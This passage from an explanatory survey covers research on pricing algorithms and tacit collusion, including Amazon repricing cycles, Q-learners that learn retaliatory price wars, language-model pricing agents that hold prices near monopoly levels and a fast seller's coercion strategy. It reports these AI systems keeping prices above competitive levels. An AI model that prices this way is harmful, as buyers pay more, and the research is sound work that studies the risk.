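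Rules that reset the price to a high level had the opposite effect. When a seller adopted one in a market with fewer than six serious competitors, the competitors' prices and the market price eventually rose by 11.4%. Software that stays a cent below the lowest price follows that price up as well as down, so prices could rise without any agreement between sellers. Musolff also found that sellers whose prices cycled daily usually reset them in the early hours of the morning, when a high price loses few sales.

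Musolff's model explains why a seller would choose to reset. Two undercutting rules drive the price to cost. So do two resetting rules, because either seller could do better by holding its price just below the other's minimum and taking every sale. But a resetting rule paired with an undercutting rule produces a lasting cycle, without any coordination between sellers or software designers. If the good costs nothing and demand is 20 minus the price, the monopoly price is 10. The resetting seller then does best with a minimum of 4 and a maximum of 16, which centres the cycle on the monopoly price. It always bears the loss from raising the price, but it still earns more than it would if both sellers permanently priced at cost.

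In these cycles, unlike Maskin and Tirole's, the same seller resets the price every time, and the price never reaches cost. The resetting seller isn't punishing anyone, because its plan relies on being undercut. When several sellers in the same market use undercutting rules, the cycle breaks down because they follow one another's low prices and ignore the seller that has reset. Cycling was rare in Musolff's data, but the test for it was strict, requiring the price to fall in at least seven steps per cycle for at least four cycles in a row.

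### Two rules that spiralled upwards

In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed that two sellers on Amazon were each asking more than a million dollars for a new copy of *The Making of a Fly*, a textbook on developmental biology. He watched the prices for several days and worked out the sellers' pricing rules. One seller repeatedly undercut the other by setting its price at 0.9983 times the other's. The other set its price at 1.270589 times the first seller's. Eisen guessed that the higher-priced seller didn't own the book and planned to buy the cheaper copy if an order came in.

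Each round of updates multiplied both prices by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.27. At that rate a price of $100 passes $23 million in 52 rounds, and the more expensive copy reached $23,698,655.93 before somebody stepped in. If the second multiplier had been 0.99, the same rules would have driven both prices towards zero. Neither rule depended on cost or on whether anyone was buying, so neither would have stopped the spiral. The prices were far above any monopoly price, and the sellers earned nothing from them.

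### Learning algorithms over ten million periods

Learning algorithms respond to lost sales, and in a market for identical goods most of them eventually compete. Bichler and colleagues tested this in a market where each unit costs sellers 0.10 and 1,000 buyers per period will pay up to 0.36. The seller with the lowest price serves all the buyers. The agents choose from 21 evenly spaced prices. The price index for this market is 0 at marginal cost and 1 at the monopoly price of 0.36.

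Because prices move in steps, any of the three lowest prices can be a competitive outcome. If both sellers charge two steps above cost, each earns two steps' margin on half the market. A seller that cut its price by one step would earn one step's margin on the whole market, which is the same profit, so neither gains by undercutting. An index of up to 0.10 therefore counts as competitive.

Bichler and colleagues paired seven standard learners in every combination, including each with a copy of itself, and ran each of the 28 markets ten times for ten million periods. Three of the learners (Exp3, BM-RM and UCB) use only the profits from prices they have tried. Another three also use the rival's price to calculate what every other price would have earned. The seventh, PPO, is a widely used reinforcement-learning method that tries to raise total profit over time.

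Twenty of the 21 markets without UCB ended in the competitive range. The exception, which ended at an index of 0.46, paired PPO with weighted fictitious play, a method that picks the best reply to a running forecast of the rival's price. Five of the seven markets with UCB were also competitive. The other two were UCB against PPO, which ended at 0.25, and UCB against itself, which stayed at 0.93.

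UCB, short for "upper confidence bound", adds a bonus to the estimated profit of prices it has rarely tried, then picks the price with the highest total. Two copies ended up at prices where either could have nearly doubled its profit in a period by undercutting the other. Neither did, because neither had learned that a cut would raise its profit. The threat of retaliation can't explain this, since UCB doesn't use the rival's price or model the rival's response.

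Competition also took a long time to develop. Markets settled within 10,000 periods when both learners used the rival's price. When neither learner worked out the profits of untried prices, markets took a median of about 600,000 periods to settle, and some took several million. A seller that adapts faster can make money before the market settles.

### How language models profit from slower learners

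Bichler and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3 Flash in this market with two main agent designs. The raw-history agent reuses the design of Fish and colleagues, so it receives the rival's past prices and posts one price in every period. The summary agent doesn't receive the rival's prices. Every 25 periods, it receives a table showing how much it sold and earned at each of its recent prices, and it returns a probability for each of the 21 prices. A program then draws the agent's prices from those probabilities until the next update.

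The summary agent played ten runs of 2,000 periods against each of four learning algorithms (Exp3, BM-RM, PPO and UCB). It took 71 to 72% of the combined profit, mostly by undercutting. Late in the runs, it was the cheaper seller in 57 to 60% of periods. The learning algorithms were still experimenting with high prices, and the agent found profitable prices just below theirs. Buyers kept 72 to 84% of the total gains from trade.

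A language model may have an advantage because it treats prices as ordered. If nobody buys at 0.25, nobody would have bought at 0.30 either, but a learner like Exp3 treats the two prices as unrelated and has to test both. Bichler and colleagues imitated the summary agent with a simple rule that keeps more than half of its previous probabilities, favours prices that recently earned money, puts less weight on prices above its current one and occasionally tries a price a few steps higher. When this rule replaced the language model, its late prices differed from the model's by 0.020 on average, or about one and a half price steps. Much of the agent's success therefore doesn't depend on reasoning about what its rival is thinking.

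The raw-history agent adapted to its opponents in more varied ways, though Bichler and colleagues ran each of these pairings only once:

- It faced a rule that raises its price by a step after a sale and lowers it after a period without one. From period 3 the agent matched the rule's price exactly. A tie counts as a sale, so both climbed to the ceiling by period 21 and stayed there.
- Against a rule that always undercuts the last price, the agent jumped to the ceiling every five periods and then stepped down ahead of the rule. It took 84% of the profit with a cycle much like those of the resetting sellers on Amazon.
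- Against coin betting, a learner that works out what every price would have earned, the agent lost. The learner stayed one or two steps below the agent's high prices and took 71% of the profit. After about 200 periods the agent gave up and both prices fell.

Language models therefore do well against slow or predictable opponents, but not against every fast learner.

### Why the information an agent sees matters

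The two designs used the same underlying model but priced differently when each played a copy of itself. Two raw-history agents charged 0.322 on average, an index of 0.85, and left buyers 15% of the gains from trade. Two summary agents charged 0.113, which is within the competitive range, and left buyers 95%.

The two designs differ in several ways, so Bichler and colleagues changed the features separately in the standard test market and ran each version five times. An index of 0 is again the competitive price, not marginal cost.

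| Version of the agent | Average price index |
|---|---|
| Raw history, rival's price visible, posts one price | 0.97 |
| Same, but returns probabilities over a menu of prices | 1.07 |
| Same, but sees only five periods and picks one price from a menu | 1.13 |
| Rival's price hidden | 0.56 |
| Summary instead of raw history | 0.53 |
| Summary and rival's price hidden | 0.31 |
| Summary, rival's price hidden, returns probabilities | 0.24 |
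| Same, but updates only every 50 periods | 0.14 |

Neither returning probabilities instead of a single price nor shortening the history lowered prices on its own. Summarising the history and hiding the rival's price produced the large falls. Every run with a summary ended below all the runs of the original design, but the effect of hiding the rival's price alone is uncertain because its five runs ranged from about 0.25 to 0.93.

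A plausible explanation is that an agent with the raw history can see that it cut its price, that its rival then cut too, and that both ended up earning less. A summary records only that some prices sold well and others didn't. If a high price fails because the rival was cheaper, the agent shifts towards lower prices, and when both agents do this they drive prices down.

The notes the agents write to themselves fit this account. When agents received raw histories and could see rival prices, they discussed the rival in 96 to 99% of their notes, for example how to avoid a price war. When they received summaries and could not see rival prices, they did so in only 3 to 6%. An agent's notes may not reveal why it chose a price, but the notes and the prices changed together. Bichler and colleagues did not force an agent to cut its price and measure the response, so these results don't show whether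 a threat of punishment kept prices high.

### One seller holds a high price and another sells below it

Real competitors are unlikely to use the same design, so Bichler and colleagues also had two different designs compete, again in the market for identical goods. One agent read the raw history. The other read summaries and returned probabilities, this time updating in every period. When both could see the other's price, they reached the top of the price range after about 45 periods. In the last 100 periods, the raw-history agent always charged the 0.36 ceiling. Its rival matched that price two-thirds of the time and otherwise charged one step less, taking the whole market each time. The rival earned 66% of the profit, and the two together earned 98% of what a monopolist would.

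Bichler and colleagues call the broader pattern "anchor-and-harvest". One seller holds or keeps restoring a high price, the anchor, and another wins customers by selling just below it. In this run, the anchoring agent did not retaliate when its rival undercut it, so the high price was not enforced by punishment. The anchoring agent earned about half as much as its rival, but far more than it would have if prices had fallen to cost.

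When the summary agent couldn't see its rival's price, prices cycled instead. The raw-history agent set a high price, lost its customers, undercut its rival for a while to win them back, and then raised its price again. Prices averaged 0.26 in the last 100 periods, and the summary agent took 71% of the profit. Hiding the rival's price lowered prices for buyers but didn't make the market competitive, because the summary agent could tell from its own sales that high prices were profitable.

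The agent that holds the high price does not always earn less. In one market, two agents each posted single prices, one using raw histories and the other using summaries. The summary agent took 86% of the profit when both could see prices, but the raw-history agent took 75% when the summary agent could not see them. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra at a medium reasoning setting and prices visible to both, the raw-history agent took 96%.

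Adding a third seller brought prices down to the competitive range, or very close to it, in all three markets that mixed raw-history agents with summary agents that returned probabilities. In a market of three raw-history agents, the sellers kept undercutting and resetting, at an average price of 0.26, while four such agents settled at the 0.36 ceiling and split the profit equally. Each of these markets ran only once, for 300 periods, so the results show what can happen but not how often, and they are not enough to conclude that a fourth seller raises prices.

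## Punishment learned by trial and error

Calvano and colleagues tested whether the threat of retaliation or mere habit keeps Q-learners' prices high. They let two Q-learners compete in the standard test market until both had settled, then forced one to cut its price and recorded how the other responded. Most later research on algorithmic collusion builds on this experiment or disputes it.

### What the Q-learners settled on

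The 15 available prices ran from 1.43 to 1.97 in steps of about 0.04. Each agent's table started with the profits it would earn if its rival priced at random forever. A session ended once the best price in each of the 225 states had stayed the same for 100,000 periods in a row. Nearly every session met this condition, after about 400,000 periods when the agents explored little and several million when they explored a lot.

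Calvano and colleagues tried 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration schedule, and the average profit index stayed between 0.70 and 0.90. They studied one combination closely (α = 0.15 and β = 0.000004), in which random exploration alone updates each cell about 20 times. With these settings, the profit index averaged 0.85 over 1,000 sessions. Both prices stopped changing in 64% of those sessions, though the two sellers often charged different prices. In the rest, prices cycled, usually between two levels.

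Profits this high could still come from poor learning, so Calvano and colleagues also tested agents that had no reason to collude. Agents with no memory of past prices can't punish anyone, and they earned only slightly more than rounding on the price menu would explain. Agents with a discount factor of 0.35, just below the 0.39 that a trigger strategy requires, had a profit index of 0.16. So the Q-learners came close to competing when competition was the only equilibrium. Contrary to the theory, the index rose slightly again at even lower discount factors. Calvano and colleagues suspect that changing the discount factor also disrupts learning.

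### The forced price cut

In about a fifth of the sessions where both sellers settled on the same price, that price was 1.78. The table below shows a typical forced cut from 1.78 to 1.58. The prices are averages from Calvano and colleagues, and the profits follow from the demand formula.

| Period | Cheat's price | Rival's price | Cheat's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | 1.78 | 1.78 | 0.32 |
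| 1 (forced cut) | 1.58 | 1.78 | 0.35 |
| 2 | about 1.55 | about 1.54 | 0.25 |
| Next few periods | rising | rising | rising |
| After 5 to 7 periods | 1.78 | 1.78 | 0.32 |

In period 1 the rival hasn't yet seen the cut, so the cheating agent gains about 0.03. In period 2 the rival cuts its own price by 13%, and the cheating agent loses about 0.07. It loses more while prices recover. Over the whole episode, it loses 3 to 4% of its discounted profit. Across all sessions, the forced cut lost money more than 95% of the time.

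The cheating agent also keeps its own price low in period 2, even though its rival's last price was still high. In training, the rival tended to cut its price next, so the agent's table already has a low value for charging a high price in that situation.

The rival dropped its price from 1.78 to about 1.54 whether the cheat had cut a little or a lot. After a small cut, both sellers went below the price the cheat had first cut to. Calvano and colleagues argue that a punishment would overshoot like this, but a system merely drifting back to its resting point would not.

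The Q-learners learned to punish only temporarily. During training, each agent regularly picks a random price, and permanent punishment would have trapped both agents at low prices after the first one. Their punishment is closer to Abreu's stick-and-carrot strategy, but milder, because prices stay above the competitive level and recover gradually.

### How a learner that knows nothing of punishment comes to punish

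Working through 225 states by hand is impractical, but den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, analysed a version with only the competitive and monopoly prices. One way to sustain high prices in that version is for both sellers to use a strategy called win-stay, lose-shift. Each seller then charges the high price if both charged the same price last period, and the low price if their prices differed. After one seller cuts its price, both charge the low price for one period and then return to the high one.

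If both sellers follow this rule with a discount factor of 0.95, their tables should converge on these values:

| Last period's prices | Value of charging 1.92 | Value of charging 1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 6.75 | 6.67 |
| Different | 6.42 | 6.64 |

Suppose a seller has just been undercut. Its rival is about to charge the low price again, so keeping the high price would earn the seller 0.12 instead of 0.22. It would also leave the two prices different, which delays the return to high prices by another period. The low price therefore has the higher value, which is the only reason the seller picks it and so punishes its rival. Because of this punishment, the table gives a first cut a value of 6.67, below the 6.75 for leaving the price alone.

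Each seller's table works well only if the other seller's table is similar, which makes the strategy hard to learn. Early in training, each agent faces a rival that prices almost at random. A low price then earns more in every state, so both agents learn to charge it. The estimated value of charging the high price after a period of high prices rises only when both sellers happen to charge it together, and falls whenever one tries it alone. Both agents therefore have to switch to the high price at about the same time. Den Boer and colleagues also calculate that win-stay, lose-shift isn't an equilibrium until random exploration falls below 29% of choices.

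In 41% of 1,000 simulations, both sellers ended up using win-stay, lose-shift. Both ended up using a permanent trigger in 2.4% and always charging the low price in 3.6%. The other 53% ended in pairs of strategies that weren't equilibria. Overall, both sellers charged the high price about 75% of the time, so many of the high prices in this small market did not come from a collusive equilibrium. *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025), which also uses a simplified market, found that the most successful Q-learners learned win-stay, lose-shift.

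### More sellers, unequal costs and changing markets

Calvano and colleagues repeated the experiment in many variants of the market. These are some of the average profit indices:

| Market | Profit index |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.85 |
| Three sellers | 0.64 |
| Four sellers | 0.56 |
| One seller's cost is 0.50 instead of 1 | 0.76 |
| One seller's cost is 0.25 instead of 1 | 0.71 |
| Large random swings in demand | 0.70 |
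| Identical goods | above 0.77 |
| 100 available prices instead of 15 | 0.70 |
| One seller enters and leaves at random | below 0.60 |

Most of these changes lower profits, as theory predicts, but none comes close to restoring competition. Profits fall with more sellers partly because learning becomes harder, as the table grows from 3,375 cells with two sellers to about 50,000 with three and more than 750,000 with four. When Calvano and colleagues gave three sellers more time to explore, the index rose to about 0.75. Punishments were longer and generally harsher than with two sellers.

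Unequal costs weakened collusion less than economists might expect. Joint profit is highest when the low-cost seller serves more customers and the high-cost seller fewer, but the agents settled on prices that favoured the high-cost seller. When the costs were 1 and 0.50, the ratio of actual profit to competitive profit was 27% higher for the high-cost seller than for the low-cost seller. Much of the fall in the index therefore reflects how the sellers split the market.

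Random entry and exit of firms weakened collusion the most. Punishments became mild, and cutting prices was profitable in a sizable share of cases. Firms often enter and leave real markets, so the baseline result probably overstates how well Q-learners would sustain high prices outside a simulation.

### The time it takes

If a shop changes its prices every hour, a million periods take 114 years. Den Boer and colleagues add that the agents' own objective gives almost no weight to such distant profits. With a discount factor of 0.95, everything earned after the first 165 periods contributes less than 0.1% of the total. During those 165 periods, the agents price almost entirely at random. They still earn more than they would under competition, but only because most of the 15 available prices are above the competitive price. When the available prices are centred on the competitive price, random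 pricing earns about 0.17 per period, compared with 0.22 under competition.

A firm that reprices every hour would value the next hour's profit at much more than 95% of this hour's, so it would give more weight to profits further ahead. But den Boer and colleagues found that Q-learning performs poorly when the discount factor is very close to 1. In their two-price market, the share of runs that ended in collusive equilibria fell to zero.

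Calvano and colleagues acknowledged the problem but replied that profits start to rise long before the agents settle, and that a firm could train its software in a simulation before using it. To test such training, they paired agents that had already settled with new partners. The profit index fell from 0.85 to about 0.20, so very little coordination carried over. The agents then relearned in less than a tenth of the original time, though to a somewhat lower level. Den Boer and colleagues object that relearning still takes far longer than 165 periods, and that a firm can't learn what its customers will pay from a simulation.

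Calvano and colleagues also expected better algorithms to learn faster, and *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) gives this some support. Frick used soft actor-critic, which replaces the Q-learner's table with neural networks. After each sale, it updates its estimates for similar prices too, while a Q-learner updates a single cell. It can choose any price in a range, and it maximises average profit, so it needs no discount factor. In the same test market, it could reach high prices within about 50,000 periods, or about six years of hourly pricing.

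These agents learned faster but punished price cuts less reliably. When Frick forced them to cut their prices for one period, the response made the cut unprofitable in only 36% of cases. In the other cases where prices were high, the cut usually gained only hundredths of a percent. Deep-learning agents also don't always collude. In the market that Bichler and colleagues studied, PPO competed against its own copy.

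### Whether a rival would use the same algorithm

The range of 0.70 to 0.90 across 10,000 settings suggests that the result doesn't depend on finely tuned parameters, but exploration faded slowly in all of those settings. In the two-price market, den Boer and colleagues found that 55% of runs ended in collusive equilibria when exploration faded very slowly, compared with 1% when it faded fast. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, found that the number of prices also matters. When they raised it from 15 to 100 and kept training at two million periods, the average price index fell from 0.64 to 0.24.

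Another problem is that both sellers use the same method. Den Boer and colleagues replaced one Q-learner with Exp3, a simple learner that Bichler and colleagues also tested. They scored each seller's discounted profit on the usual scale, with a discount factor of 0.9999. Two Q-learners each scored 0.49. When one seller switched to Exp3, it scored 0.62 and the remaining Q-learner fell to 0.26. A firm whose rival uses Q-learning would therefore do better with Exp3. At a discount factor of 0.95, the choice made almost no difference because neither algorithm has time to learn anything.

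The published version of *Artificial Collusion* concludes that, to collude, sellers would have to start the same algorithm at the same moment with the same settings, which suggests an explicit cartel agreement. The evidence doesn't fully support this conclusion. Firms that buy from the same software supplier could have matching algorithms without any agreement. The Exp3 test covers about 85,000 periods, too few for the Q-learners to finish learning. It shows that Q-learning is a poor choice during training, but not that a settled pair would break up. Calvano and colleagues listed competition between different algorithms as an open question.

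### Whether the price war is really a punishment

Den Boer and colleagues constructed a pair of strategies that produces the same price pattern without being an equilibrium. Sellers A and B both charge the high price except after a period in which A alone cut its price. If a researcher forces A to cut, both sellers charge the low price once and then return to the high price, and A loses money. But A never responds to a cut by B, so B could undercut A in every period and earn 0.37 instead of 0.34. A researcher who tested only A would wrongly conclude that the threat of punishment stopped both sellers from undercutting.

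Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, tested price rises as well as price cuts and found that both set off price wars, even though a higher price helps the rival. They also found that algorithms can settle at outcomes worse than competition and punish departures from them. Equilibrium theory allows such behaviour, but a human cartel would have no reason to punish a member for charging more, so the price wars may be a general reaction to unfamiliar prices.

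Lopes de Moraes and De Losso examined this possibility in 1,024 trained pairs, with learning switched off. They first confirmed the original finding. Forcing one seller to cut its price for one period gained it 0.035 on average but lost it 0.208 afterwards, and the cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs. They then forced one seller to raise its price to the monopoly level. In 960 pairs the rival responded by cutting its own price, from 1.78 to about 1.51 on average, and prices then recovered as they do after a forced cut.

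In 89% of pairs, every one of the 225 possible states eventually led back to the same prices. Calvano and colleagues had reported a similar figure, 92%, and noted that prices first fell and then climbed back, whatever the starting point. This weakens their argument from overshooting. The overshoot rules out a simple drift back to the old price, but it would also occur if the two tables passed through low prices after every disturbance.

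To test how well the threat works against a smarter cheat, the new study also calculated the best possible plan for each agent against its partner's fixed table, including plans that keep deviating. That plan would have raised the agent's discounted profit by 17.5% on average. Calvano and colleagues had found that both sellers were already making their best reply in about half of their sessions, and that the average shortfall was 0.2%. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso attribute the gap to the older calculation, which they read as checking only single-step changes, but their own agents also trained under somewhat different rules. In five pairs trained under the original rules, the average gain was 10.4%, though five pairs are too few to establish its usual size. The new calculation also assumes that the partner never adapts, whereas a seller that is still learning would.

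The agents do retaliate, and this makes a single price cut unprofitable. Tran and Yu found the same in a 2026 re-test, and *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) treats the learned behaviour as a version of Abreu's punishments and tries to dismantle it. But the retaliation doesn't deter every profitable deviation, and the agents also retaliate when no one has cheated. Some of the high prices survive because, once the agents stop exploring, neither tries the plans that would beat its rival. So a regulator can't detect collusion just by looking for software that reacts to rivals' price cuts. In *Algorithmic Collusion Detection*, Courthoud (2021) found that algorithms that ignore the rival's price can still keep prices high by lowering their own prices after their own deviations.

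### German petrol stations

The best-known evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, which Assad, Clark and colleagues studied in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024). German stations must disclose their prices, so both software and researchers can track every station. Pricing software that its developers advertise as AI became widely available there in 2017.

Nobody publishes which stations use it, so Assad and colleagues inferred adoption from changes in behaviour. Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the study's authors, describe the method in a summary. For each station, the researchers looked for the week with the sharpest change in each of four measures:

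- how many times a day it changed its price;
- how fast it responded to competitors' price changes;
- how strongly its price responded to crude oil prices;
- how strongly its price responded to local weather.

They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these changes fell within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations qualified, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017, as the software spread.

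Stations that adopt may differ from those that don't, for example by having better managers. The researchers therefore predicted whether a station would adopt from the share of its brand's stations that had. Head offices often help stations pay for new technology, so this share affects adoption for reasons that have little to do with conditions at any one station. Using this method, they estimated that adoption raised margins by about 15%.

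In an earlier draft, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020) reported that margins rose only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two stations, margins rose if both adopted algorithmic pricing but did not change significantly if only one did. Clark and Ershov put the increase at almost 40% in markets of two or three stations where all had adopted, while the marketing research institute MSI (2024) gives 30% in its notice for a 2024 talk by Ershov.

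According to Frick, margins rose gradually over a couple of years, about as long as human petrol sellers in another study took to learn to coordinate. Stations in markets with full adoption also became more likely to respond to a competitor's price cut by immediately cutting their own price, but no more likely to follow a price rise.

This is roughly what learned collusion would look like. Software that only predicted demand better should also have helped stations without competitors, or those whose competitor hadn't adopted it. The delay is hard to explain if the software came with high prices built in. But it is also far too short for the Q-learners of Calvano and colleagues, which would need about a century to learn at one price change an hour. If the stations' software did learn to collude, it learned faster or had a head start. Clark and Ershov say such software is first trained on historical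 data, which could have given it a head start.

Other explanations are possible. The researchers couldn't see the software, so they don't know whether neighbouring stations used the same product, which might have coordinated their prices directly. A programmer could also have written a rule that matches every price cut immediately, which would discourage undercutting without any learning. Ordinary competitors respond to price cuts too. Clark and Ershov say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by the stations or the software companies. The study didn't include a forced price cut like the one in the simulations, so the researchers couldn't establish whether undercutting would have cost a station money.

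## High prices that no threat sustains

Sellers sometimes hold high prices even though no rival would punish a cut. Without punishment, a seller in the standard test market that cut its price from the monopoly level to 1.66 would earn 22% more in every period. A program that always adds a fixed markup to cost, as some language models do, can miss this gain indefinitely, and so can learning software that misjudges what a cut would earn.

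Prices can also stay high without any such mistake, for example when one seller reprices much faster than another. Cutting prices may then be unprofitable, even though neither seller has set out to punish cuts.

### Low prices abandoned too early

Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2023), in *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing*, tested Q-learners that had no way to collude, because they cared only about current profit and didn't remember past prices. Two of these agents sold identical goods that cost 2 to make, and buyers would pay up to 10. Prices moved in steps, so the competitive price was either 2.03 or 2.13. Yet in 100 runs the median final price was 8.34, and the lowest was 5.06.

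This happens because each agent updates its estimate only for the price it has just charged. Estimates start between 10 and 20, above any possible profit, which makes the agent try many prices. Suppose its estimate for 7.90 starts at 15, and the rival happens to be cheaper whenever the agent tries that price. Each time the agent charges 7.90 and sells nothing, the estimate falls by 10%, so after 16 such periods it is 2.78. Later, both sellers happen to charge 8.00 and earn 3 each. The agent could now earn 5.90 by charging 7.90, but it never does, because its estimate for that price, 2.78, is less than 3.

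In a second version, the agent also calculates what every other price would have earned against the rival's actual price. Its estimate for 7.90 then rises whenever the rival charges 8.00, and it soon undercuts the rival. All 100 runs settled on 2.13 after about 105 periods. The agent needs to know the rival's price and the demand formula to make this calculation. But prices also fell when the agent knew only that a lower price never sells less, and this worked far better than adding random experiments.

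Adding sellers also makes high prices less common, though how much depends on demand. With identical goods, the share of runs that ended above the competitive price fell from 100% with two sellers to 71.5% with three and 2.1% with six. With logit demand, the share was still 60.6% with six sellers.

The Q-learners of Calvano and colleagues also update their estimates only for the price they charge, so faulty learning could explain part of their high prices. When Asker and colleagues gave their agents a memory and a concern for future profit, agents that calculated what other prices would have earned charged less, but still more than the competitive price. They attribute some of the remaining gap to the threat of lower future profits, but a significant part to causes other than punishment. The memoryless agents that Calvano and colleagues tested, however, charged close to competitive prices.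 Those agents sold differentiated goods and experimented for much longer, which probably corrected more of their mistakes.

Programs that operate batteries can make similar errors. Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, found that such programs quickly reached decisions that looked collusive, and that poor exploration could be the cause. They also found that a regulator could improve outcomes by intervening while the programs were still learning.

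### Learners whose estimates become linked

Random experiments would eventually correct a wrong estimate if the rival's behaviour stayed the same. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, explain why they can fail when both sellers are learning. In one of their examples, two sellers of identical goods with no costs charge either 0.50 or 2, and total sales are 3 minus the lower price. Each earns 1 if both charge 2, and 0.625 if both charge 0.50. If only one charges 0.50, it earns 1.25 and its rival earns nothing. The low price is therefore better whatever the rival does, but the learners can fall into a cycle:

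1. Both charge 2, so each estimates the value of that price at about 1.
2. One seller occasionally tries 0.50 and earns 1.25. Its estimate for 0.50 rises above 1, and it switches.
3. The other seller now sells nothing at 2. Its estimate for 2 falls until 0.50 looks better, and it switches too.
4. Both earn only 0.625, so their estimates for 0.50 fall. They rarely try 2 during this phase, so their estimates for 2 hardly change. Soon 2 looks better again, and both return to it.

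Banchio and Mantegazza call this link between the two sellers' estimates "spontaneous coupling". The agents don't remember past prices, and the second seller matches the first seller's cut only because its own sales have collapsed. Even so, the sequence of a cut, a matching cut and a recovery looks like the pricing of a cartel.

Breaking the link can take a great deal of experimentation. In a related game, two players each decide whether to put $2 into a pot that grows by 80% and is then split equally. Each does better by keeping its money, whatever the other does. The analysis guarantees that players with identical starting estimates will learn to keep their money only if they act at random at least two-thirds of the time. In studies of Q-learning, players usually act at random 10% of the time or less.

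The link also breaks if a seller calculates what the other price would have earned. When it and its rival both charge 0.50, the seller learns that charging 2 would have earned nothing, so it has no reason to return to 2. Banchio and Mantegazza proved that if one choice is always best, a learner that updates all its estimates at the same rate will find it, whatever algorithms its rivals use.

### Price experiments that coincide

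Some pricing software ignores competitors altogether and treats its seller as a monopolist. Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021), in *Frontiers*, gave two such sellers UCB, the learner that kept prices high against its own copy in the tests by Bichler and colleagues. Their sellers have no costs, and each one's sales are

q = 0.48 − 0.9p + 0.6r

where p is its own price and r is its rival's. The competitive price is 0.40 and the monopoly price is 0.80.

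If one seller alone raises its price by 0.10, it loses 0.09 in sales. If both raise their prices by 0.10, each loses only 0.03. Sellers whose prices always move together therefore see demand as 0.48 − 0.3p at a shared price p, and the best price for that demand is 0.48 / (2 × 0.3) = 0.80, the monopoly price. Either seller could raise its profit from 0.192 to 0.256 by cutting its price to 0.53 alone, but neither ever observes the result of cutting alone.

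The prices move together because UCB chooses at random only to break ties, so two copies with the same record make the same choice. Hansen and colleagues proved that with two prices and perfectly predictable demand, both sellers charge the same price from the third period on, and they charge the low price less and less often. This happens even if they start at different prices, because after two periods each seller has tried both prices while its rival charged the other one, so their records match.

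When demand is unpredictable, the sellers' records differ. In simulations with 91 prices and two million periods, prices ended near 0.80 when sales were predictable and near 0.40 when they were very noisy. When UCB was replaced with a learner that picks a random price 1% of the time, prices were competitive at every noise level. So little experimentation may have been enough to make prices competitive because this learner averages profits over its whole history, while Banchio and Mantegazza's Q-learners give more weight to recent periods.

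Price experiments are most likely to coincide when the sellers use the same software. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) found lasting high prices only when a few sellers all used UCB or all used Q-learning. When sellers used a mix of algorithms, prices quickly returned to competitive levels. But *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) found that prices can also become correlated after sellers experiment independently. Its sellers experiment only at the start, then repeatedly estimate demand without accounting for the rival's price and charge the price that looks best. Earlier studies it cites found that prices become competitive if sellers never stop experimenting independently.

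Hansen and colleagues also examined Amazon prices for 830 products. The correlation between the top two sellers' prices tended to be close to either zero or one. They used the flow of new reviews to judge how steady demand was. For products with the steadiest demand, the top two sellers charged more relative to other sellers. This fits the theory, but they couldn't see the sellers' algorithms or costs, and they don't claim that coinciding experiments are the only explanation.

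### A seller that reprices faster

Brown and MacKay (2019), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, tracked the hourly prices of allergy medicines at five large online retailers. Two could change their prices within an hour, one changed them daily, and two changed them weekly. For the same products, the daily retailer charged 10% more than the fastest retailer, and the weekly retailers charged about 30% more.

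Brown and MacKay's explanation is that a slow seller expects a fast rival to answer any price it sets. In the market of Hansen and colleagues, the fast seller's most profitable reply falls by 0.033 for every 0.10 that the slow seller cuts. The slow seller therefore wins fewer customers with a cut than it would if the rival's price stayed put, so it does best to charge more:

| | Price | Profit |
|---|---|---|
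| Both set prices at the same time | 0.400 | 0.144 each |
| Slow seller | 0.457 | 0.146 |
| Fast seller | 0.419 | 0.158 |

The fast seller responds to price cuts only with the price that earns it the most at that moment, so its response isn't a punishment. The slow seller's price isn't a mistake, because a lower one would earn it less.

In a simulation fitted to the retailers' prices and market shares, Brown and MacKay estimate that this kind of competition raised average prices by 5% and cut consumers' benefit by 4%. The estimate depends on their model, and slow retailers may be more expensive for other reasons, such as customer loyalty. Still, even the lowest price a shopper finds may be above the competitive level. MacKay and Weinstein (2022) describe a shopper who finds the same pack of allergy pills for $17, $14 and $13 and assumes that $13 is the competitive price.

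A fast seller can also use its speed to threaten a rival. In Brown and MacKay (2025), *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing*, the fast seller commits to a rule that keeps its price high while the rival charges a target price and quickly undercuts the rival otherwise. The rival gives in even if it cares only about current profit, although ordinary collusion would be impossible with such a rival. Buyers can end up worse off than under collusion. The method can work even on a rival that doesn't know it has a competitor. Whenever the rival tries a lower price, the fast seller cuts its own, so the rival gains few sales and learns that price cuts are unprofitable.

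### Random prices against a no-regret learner

A learner's regret is the extra profit it would have earned by always charging the best single price, given the prices its rival actually charged. A no-regret algorithm guarantees that average regret per period shrinks towards zero, whatever the rival does. Several common no-regret algorithms reach competitive prices when both sellers use them.

Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, showed that prices can stay high when only one seller does. Suppose two sellers, A and B, offer identical goods at no cost, and buyers will pay up to 1. With a fine grid of prices, a simple case works as follows:

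1. B draws its price at random in every period, with all prices between 0 and 1 equally likely. It ignores A's price.
2. A uses a no-regret algorithm. At a price of p, it sells whenever B's price is higher, so it earns p(1 − p) on average. The best price is 0.50, and A must charge close to that in nearly every period to avoid regret.
3. A earns 0.25 per period. B sells in half of the periods, at an average price of 0.25, and earns 0.125.
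4. Buyers pay 0.375 on average, although competition would bring the price close to zero.

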